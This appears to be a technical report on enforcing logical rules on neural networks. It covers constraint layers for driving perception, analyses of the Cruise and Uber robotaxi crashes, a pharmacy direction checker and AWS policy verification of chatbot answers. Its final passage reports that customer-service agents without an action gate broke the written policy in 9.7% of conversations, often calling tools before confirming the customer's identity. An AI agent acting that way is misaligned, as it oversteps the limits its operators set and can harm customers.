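The labels already obey every rule, so a large number of them may provide much of the same information as the penalty. With all the labels, only the Łukasiewicz version still helped, and the Gödel version made the detector worse. These scores come from the training round that did best on the validation videos, so they may be slightly too high.

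Memory was also an obstacle, because the standard calculation stores an entry for every combination of box, rule and label. Stoian and colleagues estimate that this would take over 100 GiB. Most rules mention only two labels, so most entries are empty, and the team reduced the memory needed to less than 25 GiB by skipping them.

### Making a violation impossible

A hard constraint changes the output itself. *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021) places a fixed formula after the network's last layer. The rule "if something is crossing and is not a cyclist, it is a pedestrian" becomes

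$$\mathit{ped}' = \max\big(\mathit{ped},\ \min(\mathit{cross},\,1-\mathit{cyc})\big).$$

If the network outputs 0.8 for crossing, 0.3 for cyclist and 0.4 for pedestrian, the layer raises pedestrian to 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, the system then reports a crossing pedestrian instead of an unidentified crossing object.

A layer can enforce the traffic-light rule in a similar way by limiting green:

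$$g' = \min(g,\,1-r) = \min(0.6,\,0.1) = 0.1.$$

Whenever the score for red is above 0.5, the score for green is now below it, so the system cannot report both at that threshold. This holds for every image, including images unlike any in the training data. The 2021 method works only for rules that contain at least one positive label. In *CCN+*, Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues extended the approach to all of propositional logic, which covers every rule in ROAD-R.

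The formula keeps the network's score for red and adjusts the score for green. If engineers wrote it the other way round, it would lower the score for red to $1-0.6 = 0.4$, and the system would report a green light although the network was more confident that the light was red. Both versions satisfy the rule, so engineers need another reason to choose between them. They can choose the first on safety grounds, since an unnecessary stop is usually less dangerous than running a red light.

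Giunchiglia and colleagues' ROAD-R experiments used a constraint solver instead of a formula to find the permitted set of labels with the lowest total penalty for changes. If every change carries the same penalty, removing red is as good as removing green. This version lowered the accuracy of all six detectors. A better version sets the penalty for removing a label by multiplying the detector's confidence in that label by its general accuracy on it. If the detector is equally accurate on both colours, the penalty is 0.9 units for removing red and 0.6 for removing green, so the solver removes green. The search took about a millisecond.

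RCGRU was the most accurate of the original detectors, and its results show the effect of each remedy separately. The stricter score requires a closer match between the predicted and true boxes.

| Version of the detector | Predictions that break a rule | Accuracy | Accuracy, stricter score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | at least 92% | 30.78 | 15.98 |
| Łukasiewicz penalty | no significant reduction | 31.78 | 17.26 |
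| Solver, equal costs | none | 30.56 | 15.97 |
| Solver, weighted costs | none | 30.78 | 16.03 |
| Penalty and weighted solver | none | 31.81 | 17.27 |

The penalty produced almost all of the accuracy gain, and the solver removed all the violations. The gain of about one point is less certain than it appears in the table, because Giunchiglia and colleagues tried several penalty weights and thresholds and reported the best results. The Łukasiewicz penalty slightly lowered the accuracy of another detector, SlowFast.

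Training a network with an output layer in place can also improve its accuracy. *PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) reports an increase from 28.8 to 30.3 on ROAD-R. The software reads the rules from a text file and can also correct the outputs of a finished model that users cannot retrain.

A hard constraint guarantees that the system follows a rule, even where the rule is wrong. For example, one such rule requires every traffic light to be red, yellow or green. During a power cut, the layer that enforces this rule would force the system to report a colour for an unlit light.

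### Layers for richer rules

*Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) describes the ROAD-R rules as very simple, because most only state that two labels exclude each other. Perception systems also report distances, sizes and speeds, which need numerical rules. PiShield accepts linear inequalities, for example that an object's upper edge must be at least as high as its lower edge, but it requires all of them to hold at once.

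Some rules need an "or". If a barrier runs along the middle of a road, between 4 and 5 metres from the kerb, the centre of a vehicle must be at most 4 metres *or* at least 5 metres from the kerb. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025) handles such gaps in software that generates tables of artificial data. It adds a layer that calculates the two edges of the forbidden range and moves any value between them to the nearer edge, so 4.3 metres would become 4. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (2025) guarantees compliance for a whole probability distribution, which is useful when the planner also needs a measure of uncertainty.

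*DisjunctiveNet* (2026) allows any combination of linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not", and the numbers in them may depend on the input. For example, a car approaches a stationary object straight ahead at its own speed, so a rule could require that the object is moving or that the reported closing speed is within 1 m/s of the car's speedometer reading. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the network reports a stationary object with a closing speed of 5 m/s, the layer has to change either the "stationary" label or the closing speed. Because the speedometer reading does not come from the network, this rule can expose errors that comparing labels would miss.

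Richer rules take more computation. Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026) report in *CASPER* that previous layers that guaranteed compliance with the rules became too slow on large problems, while faster methods gave up the guarantee. Their layer decides one output at a time. Before deployment, a program computes which values each output may take once the earlier outputs are fixed. During use, the layer picks the most probable permitted value and raises its probability just above those of the other values.

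Suppose a network gives a traffic light probabilities of 0.3 for red, 0.2 for amber and 0.5 for green, but the system has already reported green for the crossing road, so only red is permitted. The layer averages the red and green probabilities, then separates them by a small margin such as 0.01, giving 0.405 for red and 0.395 for green. If the report about the crossing road was wrong, this step turns a correct green into a false red.

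On simulated maps of 30 × 30 squares, CASPER found valid paths every time. Approximate methods found them in less than 7% of cases, and the exact methods ran out of time. On Sudoku puzzles, CASPER completed 66% of the boards correctly, compared with 25% for the best scalable method without the layer. Since CASPER guarantees that its outputs obey the rules, the other 34% are presumably valid grids that are not the solution.

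A general solver may still give better corrections than a specialised layer. In Buleshnyi and colleagues' experiments, exact repair by a solver outperformed correction layers that use faster approximations. These tests, like CASPER's, used artificial tasks or puzzles, so they don't show how well the layers would work on street images.

### Common-sense rules about a scene

Some useful knowledge is only usually true. The Lamarr Institute's *Plants don’t walk on the street* describes work at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS on semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as "road" or "plant" to every pixel. Fog, snow or deliberate tampering can make the network label a person on a crossing as a plant. A human would notice immediately that a plant is unlikely to be there.

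The researchers wrote rules about pedestrians, traffic signs and traffic lights, based on an object's colour, what lies under or behind it, and its distance from other objects. Under one rule, an object that stands on a pedestrian path near traffic lights is a pedestrian. Such an object could also be a dog, so the rule has a weight, which a program learns from annotated images. A method called probabilistic soft logic combines the weighted rules with the network's predictions.

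Suppose "on the path" has a truth value of 0.9 and "near traffic lights" has 0.8. Under the Łukasiewicz "and", the condition has a value of $0.9+0.8-1 = 0.7$. If the network gives "pedestrian" only 0.2, the rule falls short by 0.5, and the method searches for a set of classes that reduces the weighted shortfall over all the rules. Strong evidence from the network can still outweigh a rule, so the rules are soft constraints even though they are applied during operation.

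In the first experiments, the rules made segmentation more robust to natural image distortions. But the researchers took the object outlines from the correct, human-made segmentation. The rules therefore only had to classify objects that someone had already found, and the results do not cover cases where the network misses a person entirely. The institute notes that a real system would have to get the outlines from sensors that are probably not entirely reliable.

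*NeuroShield* (2026) uses related knowledge to defend against deliberate attacks. During training, its rules link each traffic sign to the correct shape and colour. An attacker who wants a stop sign to be classified as a speed limit sign may then also have to disguise its octagonal shape. This makes an attack harder, but if the same network recognises the sign, its shape and its colour, one altered image could cause errors in all three.

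### Consistent reports that are false

Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothes steps out from behind a parked van. The detector draws a box around the van, labels it "medium vehicle, stopped, parking", and reports a green traffic light, but it doesn't draw a box around the pedestrian. The report satisfies all 243 ROAD-R rules, because each rule applies to the labels of a single box and the pedestrian has no box. An output layer that enforces the rules would therefore pass the report on unchanged.

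A box's labels can also satisfy the rules and still be wrong. Labeling a crossing pedestrian as a crossing cyclist breaks no rule, although a planner might then predict that the person will move much faster. The rules exclude all but about one in 440,000 label combinations, but this leaves about 5 million for each box, with no way to tell from the rules which is correct.

*Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (2024) defines a network's output as symbol-correct if the symbols the network passes to its logical part match what is in the input. The final answer can be correct even when these symbols are wrong. For example, if a network reads the handwritten digits 3 and 5 as 2 and 6, an adding program still returns the correct sum, 8.

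Rules can catch more errors when they compare a report with other information. A person who was in the middle of the road a tenth of a second ago must still be nearby, so a rule about consecutive images could flag a pedestrian who suddenly disappears. That rule would not help if the detector missed the pedestrian in every image, but a laser scanner could supply the missing information. If the scanner registers an obstacle where the camera system reports an empty road, another rule could require the car to slow down.

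### Using consistency in a safety argument

A hard constraint can guarantee that, if the layer works correctly, the planner never receives a report that breaks the listed rules. Engineers can then design and test the planner for reports that give each traffic light exactly one colour, but they still need separate evidence that the colour is correct.

A broken rule also serves as a warning, because if the rule is true, at least one label must be wrong. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 reports contain an error, and 300 of those 1,000 break a rule. If the car handles the 300 safely, for example by slowing down, 700 faulty reports remain among the other 99,700, so the error rate falls from 1% to about 0.7%. To claim such an improvement, engineers would have to measure how many dangerous errors break a rule. Missing a pedestrian is a dangerous error that never breaks a ROAD-R rule.

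In Littlewood and Rushby's terms, a contradiction is only a proxy for an error, so their product bound does not apply even if the checking program has no bugs.

Automatic repair can hide the warning that contradictory outputs provide. If the network outputs 0.9 for red and 0.6 for green on the same light, the layer reports an ordinary red light, and the planner receives no sign of the contradiction. Developers can avoid this by recording the original outputs and sending an alarm with the corrected report. If they train the network with the layer in place, they should also check whether the original outputs still reveal the network's mistakes.

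Giunchiglia and colleagues point out that rules can also improve the data by preventing annotation errors, and that writing 243 rules took negligible work compared with annotating the videos.

### Whether larger models make the rules unnecessary

One objection is that a sufficiently capable model would learn from examples that a light is never both red and green. Buleshnyi and colleagues provide some support for this. They built a generator that produces logical rules and data that obey them, and compared several ways of learning. On tasks with yes-or-no outputs, the most accurate method was a model that predicts the outputs one after another. It never received the rules but broke almost none of them. Such a model can use its earlier answers, so it can learn to avoid "green" after predicting "red".

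They also compared a plain network with DeepProbLog, a method that builds logical rules into learning, on tasks where the training data contained only indirect answers. DeepProbLog did better when the rules were informative and the network had low capacity. This result and the finding that penalties help less as labelled data increase suggest that rules will add less accuracy to larger models trained on more data.

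The experiments used artificial data in which every training example obeyed the rules. They don't measure how often a large vision model contradicts itself in heavy rain or in an unfamiliar city. The finding of "almost no" violations is also statistical, so some can still occur. If a model breaks a rule once in 100,000 reports and the car processes 100 reports a second, the model would produce a contradiction about every 17 minutes. A solver or output layer can remove these contradictions with little computation, so there is still a reason to keep one if the planner depends on consistent reports.

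However, the rules would become less useful as a warning system. A model that has learned to avoid contradictions can still miss a pedestrian, and fewer of its remaining errors would break a rule.

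## Two robotaxi crashes in which explicit rules did not protect

A car can follow every rule its engineers wrote and still injure someone if those rules act on wrong information about the scene. Investigators have reconstructed two crashes in enough detail to separate perception errors from the decisions of explicit rules. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian it had just hit. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman crossing the road.

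### San Francisco: a stop and then a pull-over

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a pedestrian crossing against a red signal paused in front of a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph (35 km/h) and threw her into the next lane. A Cruise robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove on, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise (2024) published the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report on the crash, together with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Stanford CIS (2024), a law and technology centre at Stanford University, pointed out that the analysis was heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. These are stronger reasons to doubt Exponent's judgements about what the car could have avoided than to doubt the recorded times and speeds.

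| Seconds from contact | Car's speed | Event | Source of the car's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | Nissan hits the pedestrian | Perception identifies both correctly |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | Pedestrian lands in the car's lane | Perception tracks her only intermittently |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | Car starts to brake and steer right | Perception reports occupied space ahead, and the planner responds |
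| 0 | 18.6 mph | Front bumper hits the pedestrian | Perception places her beside the car, which is false |
| After contact | falling | Software selects a pull-over | Explicit rule for side collisions |
| 1.78 | 0 | Car stops for less than 0.1 seconds | Braking continues from before |
| 1.83 | up to 7.7 mph | Car moves off and drags her | Pull-over rule, using a faulty map |
| 5.8 | falling | Car begins an immediate stop | Explicit rule for vehicle faults |
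| 8.8 | 0 | Car comes to rest | |

After detecting a collision, the software chose a response according to what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. The rules treated anything other than a vehicle or large object as a vulnerable person, so the response was the same even though the car had stopped recognising the pedestrian as a pedestrian.

Cruise's engineers had no equally cautious assumption for the location of the impact. The software inferred it from the pedestrian's last tracked position before contact. She was lying on the ground, and the laser scanners that supplied this position detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software classified the crash as a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but for a side collision the rules prescribed an "outermost lane stop", which moves the car out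 of traffic.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so it did not need to move. But its digital map had the edge of that lane wrong, and the software kept looking for a place to stop. The car would probably have stayed where it was if either the impact location or the map had been correct, although Exponent does not draw this conclusion.

Other signals could have revealed the mistake. The pedestrian's lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the anti-lock brakes activated 0.23 seconds after contact, when a front wheel ran over her. The car eventually stopped because its left rear wheel had turned differently from the other three, which a diagnostic rule treated as a fault.

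Exponent judged that the car might have hit the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would have been early enough. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the car did, so the software had about two seconds to respond. It had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but the planner checked only whether either of them would enter the car's own path. A human driver would probably have hit her too, because drivers typically need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

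### Tempe: five seconds of changing labels

In 2018 Uber was testing its driving software in modified Volvo XC90s, with one employee at the wheel to take over in an emergency. On the night of 18 March, one of these cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. The following timeline comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

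| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Label from perception | Path predicted by the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | vehicle and other, alternating | stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | bicycle | stationary |
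| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | bicycle | in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | bicycle | in the car's path |

The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, but its label for her kept changing and was never "pedestrian". The changing labels need not have been fatal, because she was moving steadily across the road, but explicit rules turned them into wrong predictions of her path.

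Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its earlier positions and treated it as new. The software then predicted the object's path from the typical goal of that kind of object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along the lane, and that an object labelled "other", which had no goal, would stay where it was. Its predictions for the woman therefore switched between standing still and travelling along the next lane, while she walked towards the path of the car.

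At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and separate emergency rules applied. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. The software then suppressed braking for one second so that it could verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over.

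After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this could still prevent the crash. If not, it would sound an alarm and begin to slow the car gradually. Its rules did not allow it to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe. In Tempe the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

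The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down from about six seconds until one second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Unlike the verified backup controller in a Simplex design, Uber's backup was a person whom the company rarely checked, and the software did not alert her when it began to suppress braking.

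### Rules applied to a false description

Cruise's pull-over rule was reasonable for the collision its software reported, since a car that stops in traffic can cause another crash, but the software had misreported the collision. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise told regulators that the fault could recur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in front of the car. It recalled 950 driving systems to update their collision detection software and said that with the update the car would have remained stationary. Cruise did not explain how the new version chooses a response.

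Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles in total, so the expected number of such collisions was between 0.05 and 0.5, and road testing was unlikely to reveal the fault. A review of the rules might have found it by checking what the car would do if each input were wrong, although no investigator says so.

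More independent sensing might also have helped. A contact sensor along the bumper could have shown that the impact was at the front, even when the laser scanners could not see the pedestrian. Engineers could also have used the anti-lock braking event, which came more than 1.5 seconds before the car moved off again. This is a judgement from the timeline, not one of Exponent's findings. Wheel sensors and laser scanners measure different things, so they are less likely to fail together than two programs that use the same scan.

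A more cautious fallback would be for the car to stay still after any contact with a possible person until someone has checked the surroundings. A Waymo robotaxi did something similar after hitting a child in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB, it stopped in its lane almost immediately and moved to the kerb only after a remote employee had sent it directions. The comparison is limited because the child had already walked to the kerb, so nobody was under the car. Waiting also carries risks, since a stationary car can block an ambulance or be hit from behind.

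Cruise did not use its revised rules for long. California had suspended its driverless permit on 24 October 2023, accusing the company of not disclosing the pull-over. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise had ceased operations by the time NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation in its *ODI Resume* (2025).

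### Situations missing from the specification

Uber's prediction rules did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a marked crossing. The software could still predict a path across the road from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that the design did not account for jaywalking, which is common in cities.

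Others at Uber had foreseen this situation. The company trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. But nobody had put this knowledge into the driving software's specification.

After the crash, Uber added crossing the road as a possible goal for any pedestrian and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software correctly identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before it and avoided her. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash its engineers already knew in detail, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual situations.

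A better specification could depend less on labels and require the software to assume that any moving object may continue in its observed direction until evidence shows otherwise. This rule would have applied to the woman whether the software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. The NTSB did not propose this exact rule, but it is close to Uber's decision to keep the earlier positions. The RSS distance formulas alone would not have supplied this prediction, because a car has to know which road users may enter its path before it can apply them.

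Cruise's software had a similar gap in the San Francisco crash. It could predict the movements of two road users near the car, but its planner did not account for what would happen if they hit each other. Engineers could add a rule that slows the car when a collision in the next lane appears likely. But dense traffic contains many apparent near misses, so a cautious version of this rule would often make the car brake unnecessarily.

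### Protection weakened to avoid false interventions

Uber introduced the one-second delay because its software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and braking hard for each of them could have endangered drivers behind. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system under development. It objected to combining the delay with a rule against hard braking when a crash was unavoidable, because this left the operator as the main protection in the most dangerous situations.

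Rough arithmetic from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the delay alone would have achieved little. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. The rate at which braking could build up was limited to 5 m/s³, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s² and would still have hit the woman at more than 30 mph. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. Predicting her path sooner would have helped more.

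The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, with a separate radar and camera, but Uber switched it off whenever the test software was driving. Volvo and Uber said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. They did not cite false alarms as a reason.

Volvo simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and when braking would have begun, the car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the maximum speed Volvo designed the pedestrian function for. But the British organisation Thatcham Research repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy and a standard car of the same model. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed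 down significantly before hitting it.

By the time Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities between the braking commands, so Volvo's system could stay on. Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and put a second employee back in each car. It reported no increase in false alarms, but the new tests were on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. At 7 m/s², stopping from 25 mph takes about 9 metres, compared with 29 metres from 45 mph, so the software could wait longer before deciding to brake. It is less clear whether Uber could have removed the delay at its former speeds.

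Unnecessary braking can be a serious defect too. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) describes a recall of software from before May 2024 that had been available to up to 1,194 vehicles. Urgent Communications' *Entire Cruise robotaxi fleet recalled for unexpected braking* reports that these cars could brake unexpectedly when a cyclist or vehicle approached from behind, which made a collision more likely. Engineers therefore have good reason to limit false interventions. But if they do so by delaying or disabling a protective layer, they also need to measure how many real dangers it will then miss.

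### A school bus in Austin, 2026

False inputs can also come from people. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled its self-driving vehicles in December 2025. By then, Texas officials had counted at least 19 cases that school year in which its cars illegally passed a school bus. The safety researcher Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully solve the problem.

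The best-documented later case happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped with red lights flashing and two stop arms extended, and a Waymo car was the first to stop for it, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The car then sent a remote employee in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The employee answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB's preliminary account. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

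As in Cruise's pull-over, the software acted on a false description, but this time a person supplied it. Making a car wait for human confirmation after a collision could fail in the same way, because the person who checks may be wrong. Waymo could let the car move on only when both the remote employee and the car's software find the signals inactive, though the NTSB does not propose this in its preliminary account. But if the employee judges from the car's cameras, a poor image could mislead both. And if the car wrongly detects active signals, it might wait behind a parked bus indefinitely.

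In the spring, the NTSB added another incident to its investigation, from 25 March, in which a Waymo car passed an Austin bus while children were boarding, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

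## Language models checked against written rules

In both robotaxi crashes, explicit rules acted on a false description of the street. A similar problem arises when rules check a language model, a network trained on text to produce more text. The model outputs a sentence, and a program can apply a rule to it only after it has been interpreted. In most current systems, another learned component interprets it.

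### A pharmacy system that stops when information is missing

*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, a system that Amazon Pharmacy tested on directions such as "take one tablet by mouth once daily". Doctors write these directions in many styles and abbreviations. A technician retypes them in a standard form, and a pharmacist checks the result. A direction that the pharmacist sends back because of an error counts as a near miss. Some errors could be fatal, such as typing "daily" instead of "weekly" for methotrexate.

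MEDIC suggests a direction to the technician. Fixed rules first standardise the doctor's text. A small language model, trained on 1,000 expert-labelled directions and artificial variations of them, then picks out the verb, dose, route, frequency and any extra information. Finally, a program assembles these components into a sentence with the help of a medicine database. It makes no suggestion if:

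- a component conflicts with the database;
- the model has found several values for one component;
- there is a dose but no verb;
- there is no frequency;
- the medicine is a tablet or capsule and there is no dose.

Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with two language models that write the whole direction. They trained one, T5, on 1.5 million past directions. The other, Claude, is a general-purpose model that received up to ten examples with each request. Reviewers checked the suggestions for 1,200 prescriptions and counted errors that could have become near misses. T5 made 1.51 times as many as MEDIC (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.31), and the best version of Claude made 4.38 times as many (3.13 to 6.64).

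MEDIC's advantage over T5 comes entirely from the cases where it stopped without making a suggestion. It made a suggestion in about 80% of cases (the team rounded this figure for confidentiality). For every 100 errors MEDIC made, T5 made 58 in the same cases and about 93 in the remaining fifth, so T5's error rate was roughly six times as high in the cases where MEDIC stopped. The stopping rules had picked out prescriptions that were also hard for a different model, and T5's own confidence scores were not useful for identifying them.

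These figures suggest that T5 with MEDIC's stopping rules would have made the fewest errors, but Pais and colleagues did not test that combination. They also counted no error when MEDIC stopped, although the technician then has to write the direction without help and may make a mistake. They found no significant difference between MEDIC and T5 in clinically severe errors.

In live use, near misses involving directions fell by 33% (26% to 40%) compared with the pharmacy's previous system, which already combined rules and machine learning. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the pharmacy may have contributed. The newest general models the team examined date from December 2023, so the comparison with Claude is weak evidence about current ones.

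The five rules can't catch every error in the extraction step. If the model changes "weekly" to "daily", the direction still has a verb, a dose and a single frequency, so it violates none of the last four rules. The first rule helps only if the database lists a frequency for that medicine. If the rules miss the error, the technician or the pharmacist has to catch it.

### A leave policy translated into logic

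Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a more general method that compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the customer's rules. Its *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains the method with an example about parental leave.

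Suppose a staff handbook states that full-time employees who have worked for more than 12 months are eligible for parental leave. A language model translates this into three variables and a rule:

$$(\mathit{fullTime}\wedge \mathit{months}>12)\Rightarrow \mathit{eligible}.$$

A person then reviews the rule. This is easy to do badly, because the rule looks right but doesn't exclude anyone. In one procedure that AWS recommends, the software generates situations that the rules permit, and the reviewer marks any that should be impossible. Here it might generate a full-time employee who is eligible after three months. The reviewer rejects this, which leads to a second rule:

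$$\mathit{eligible}\Rightarrow(\mathit{fullTime}\wedge \mathit{months}>12).$$

An employee asks the company's chatbot, "I'm full-time and I've been here for 18 months. Can I take parental leave?" The chatbot answers yes. Language models translate the question into the premises $\mathit{fullTime}=\text{true}$ and $\mathit{months}=18$ and the answer into the claim $\mathit{eligible}=\text{true}$.

A solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. Here it looks for a case in which the rules and premises are true but the claim is false. The first rule makes every full-time employee with 18 months of service eligible, so no such case exists and the claim is valid. The next table shows how the second rule affects the results when the chatbot answers "yes, you are eligible".

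| What the employee states | Result with the first rule only | Result with both rules |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months | valid | valid |
| Full-time, 8 months | satisfiable | invalid |
| 18 months, working hours not mentioned | satisfiable | satisfiable |

"Satisfiable" means the answer is consistent with the policy but does not follow from it. The solver then gives one case in which the answer is true and one in which it is false, and the chatbot can use these to ask whether the employee works full-time. The check only reports its findings, so the company's software must control whether the answer is shown.

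AWS states that the solver's result is correct if the translation is. To reduce translation errors, several language models translate each question and answer separately, and the solver tests whether the translations mean the same thing. If they don't, the system reports an ambiguity. But the models can all make the same mistake, much as two channels can fail together when both find the same demands hard. Suppose the variable counts months of continuous service and an employee writes, "I've been here for 18 months, apart from a year abroad." If every model records 18, the solver will prove from a false premise that the employee is eligible.

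The policy may also lack a variable for something important. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who wants to submit homework late because of "a fake doctor's note". If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the system may confirm that the student can submit the homework late.

### What the 99% soundness figure measures

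Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* that their method exceeds 99% soundness. In a later version, An, Bayless and colleagues define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. They tested the system three times on each of 563 answers to questions about policy documents, without human review of the translated policies.

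| | Approved as valid | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Incorrect answers | 10 | 548 |

The system made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.4%, but a checker that approved nothing would score 100%. The system also failed to confirm 85% of the correct answers, and 10 of its 179 approvals, or 5.6%, were wrong. An and colleagues chose soundness because their customers want to know how often a request will lead to a wrong approval. An employee who has received an approved answer would probably care more about how often approved answers are wrong.

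AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In this test the system recognised 15% of correct answers, although readers could easily take the claim to mean that it recognises 99% of them. Its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

The experiment also indicates that the system makes few wrong approvals mainly because it requires three translations of each answer to agree. With a single translation per answer, it made 27 wrong approvals and 317 correct ones. Three language-model judges that had to agree, without a logic solver, made 30 wrong approvals and 366 correct ones, so the solver alone gave little advantage. Requiring three translations to agree cut the system's wrong approvals to 10 but nearly halved the correct ones. It also adds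 computation, and a check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

The solver can still find cases that a language model overlooks. In one example, a park charges seniors a discounted fee and lets visitors pay partly with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value. A chatbot tells a senior that $35.40 is not enough to get in. Two Claude models from 2025 accepted this answer, but the solver found that a visitor who buys 15 credits can enter for about $35.34.

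In a small case study of an airline's refund policy, human review reduced wrong approvals from two to none and raised the share of correct answers confirmed from 25% to 45.5%. But the test contained only 18 incorrect answers, so by the rule of three the true rate of wrong approvals could still be about one in six. Only about a third of the test cases were kept out of the review.

A chatbot can also use the solver's feedback to revise its answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. The same system judged the revised answers, so some of the increase could come from wrong approvals.

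Amazon's researchers ran all these tests on their own product. They made most of the incorrect answers by mechanically altering correct ones, for example by removing a condition, and they acknowledge that real chatbot errors may differ. They have not published their extended dataset, and no one appears to have evaluated the system independently.

### Testing an agent's action before it happens

A language model can also act as an agent that uses tools to change bookings or make payments. Engineers can place a gate between the agent and its tools, much as a shield blocks unsafe actions in reinforcement learning. Suppose a customer-service agent requests a refund of $80 for an order. The gate checks in the database that the order belongs to this customer, that the customer paid at least $80 for it and that the order has not already been refunded. If a condition fails, the gate blocks the request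 and returns the reason, so the agent can try something else.

Researchers often test such gates on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with a written policy for the agent to follow. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports that agents without a gate broke the policy in 9.7% of conversations, as judged by a language model. Many of the tool calls the gate stopped came too early, usually before the agent had confirmed the customer's identity or looked up the relevant record.

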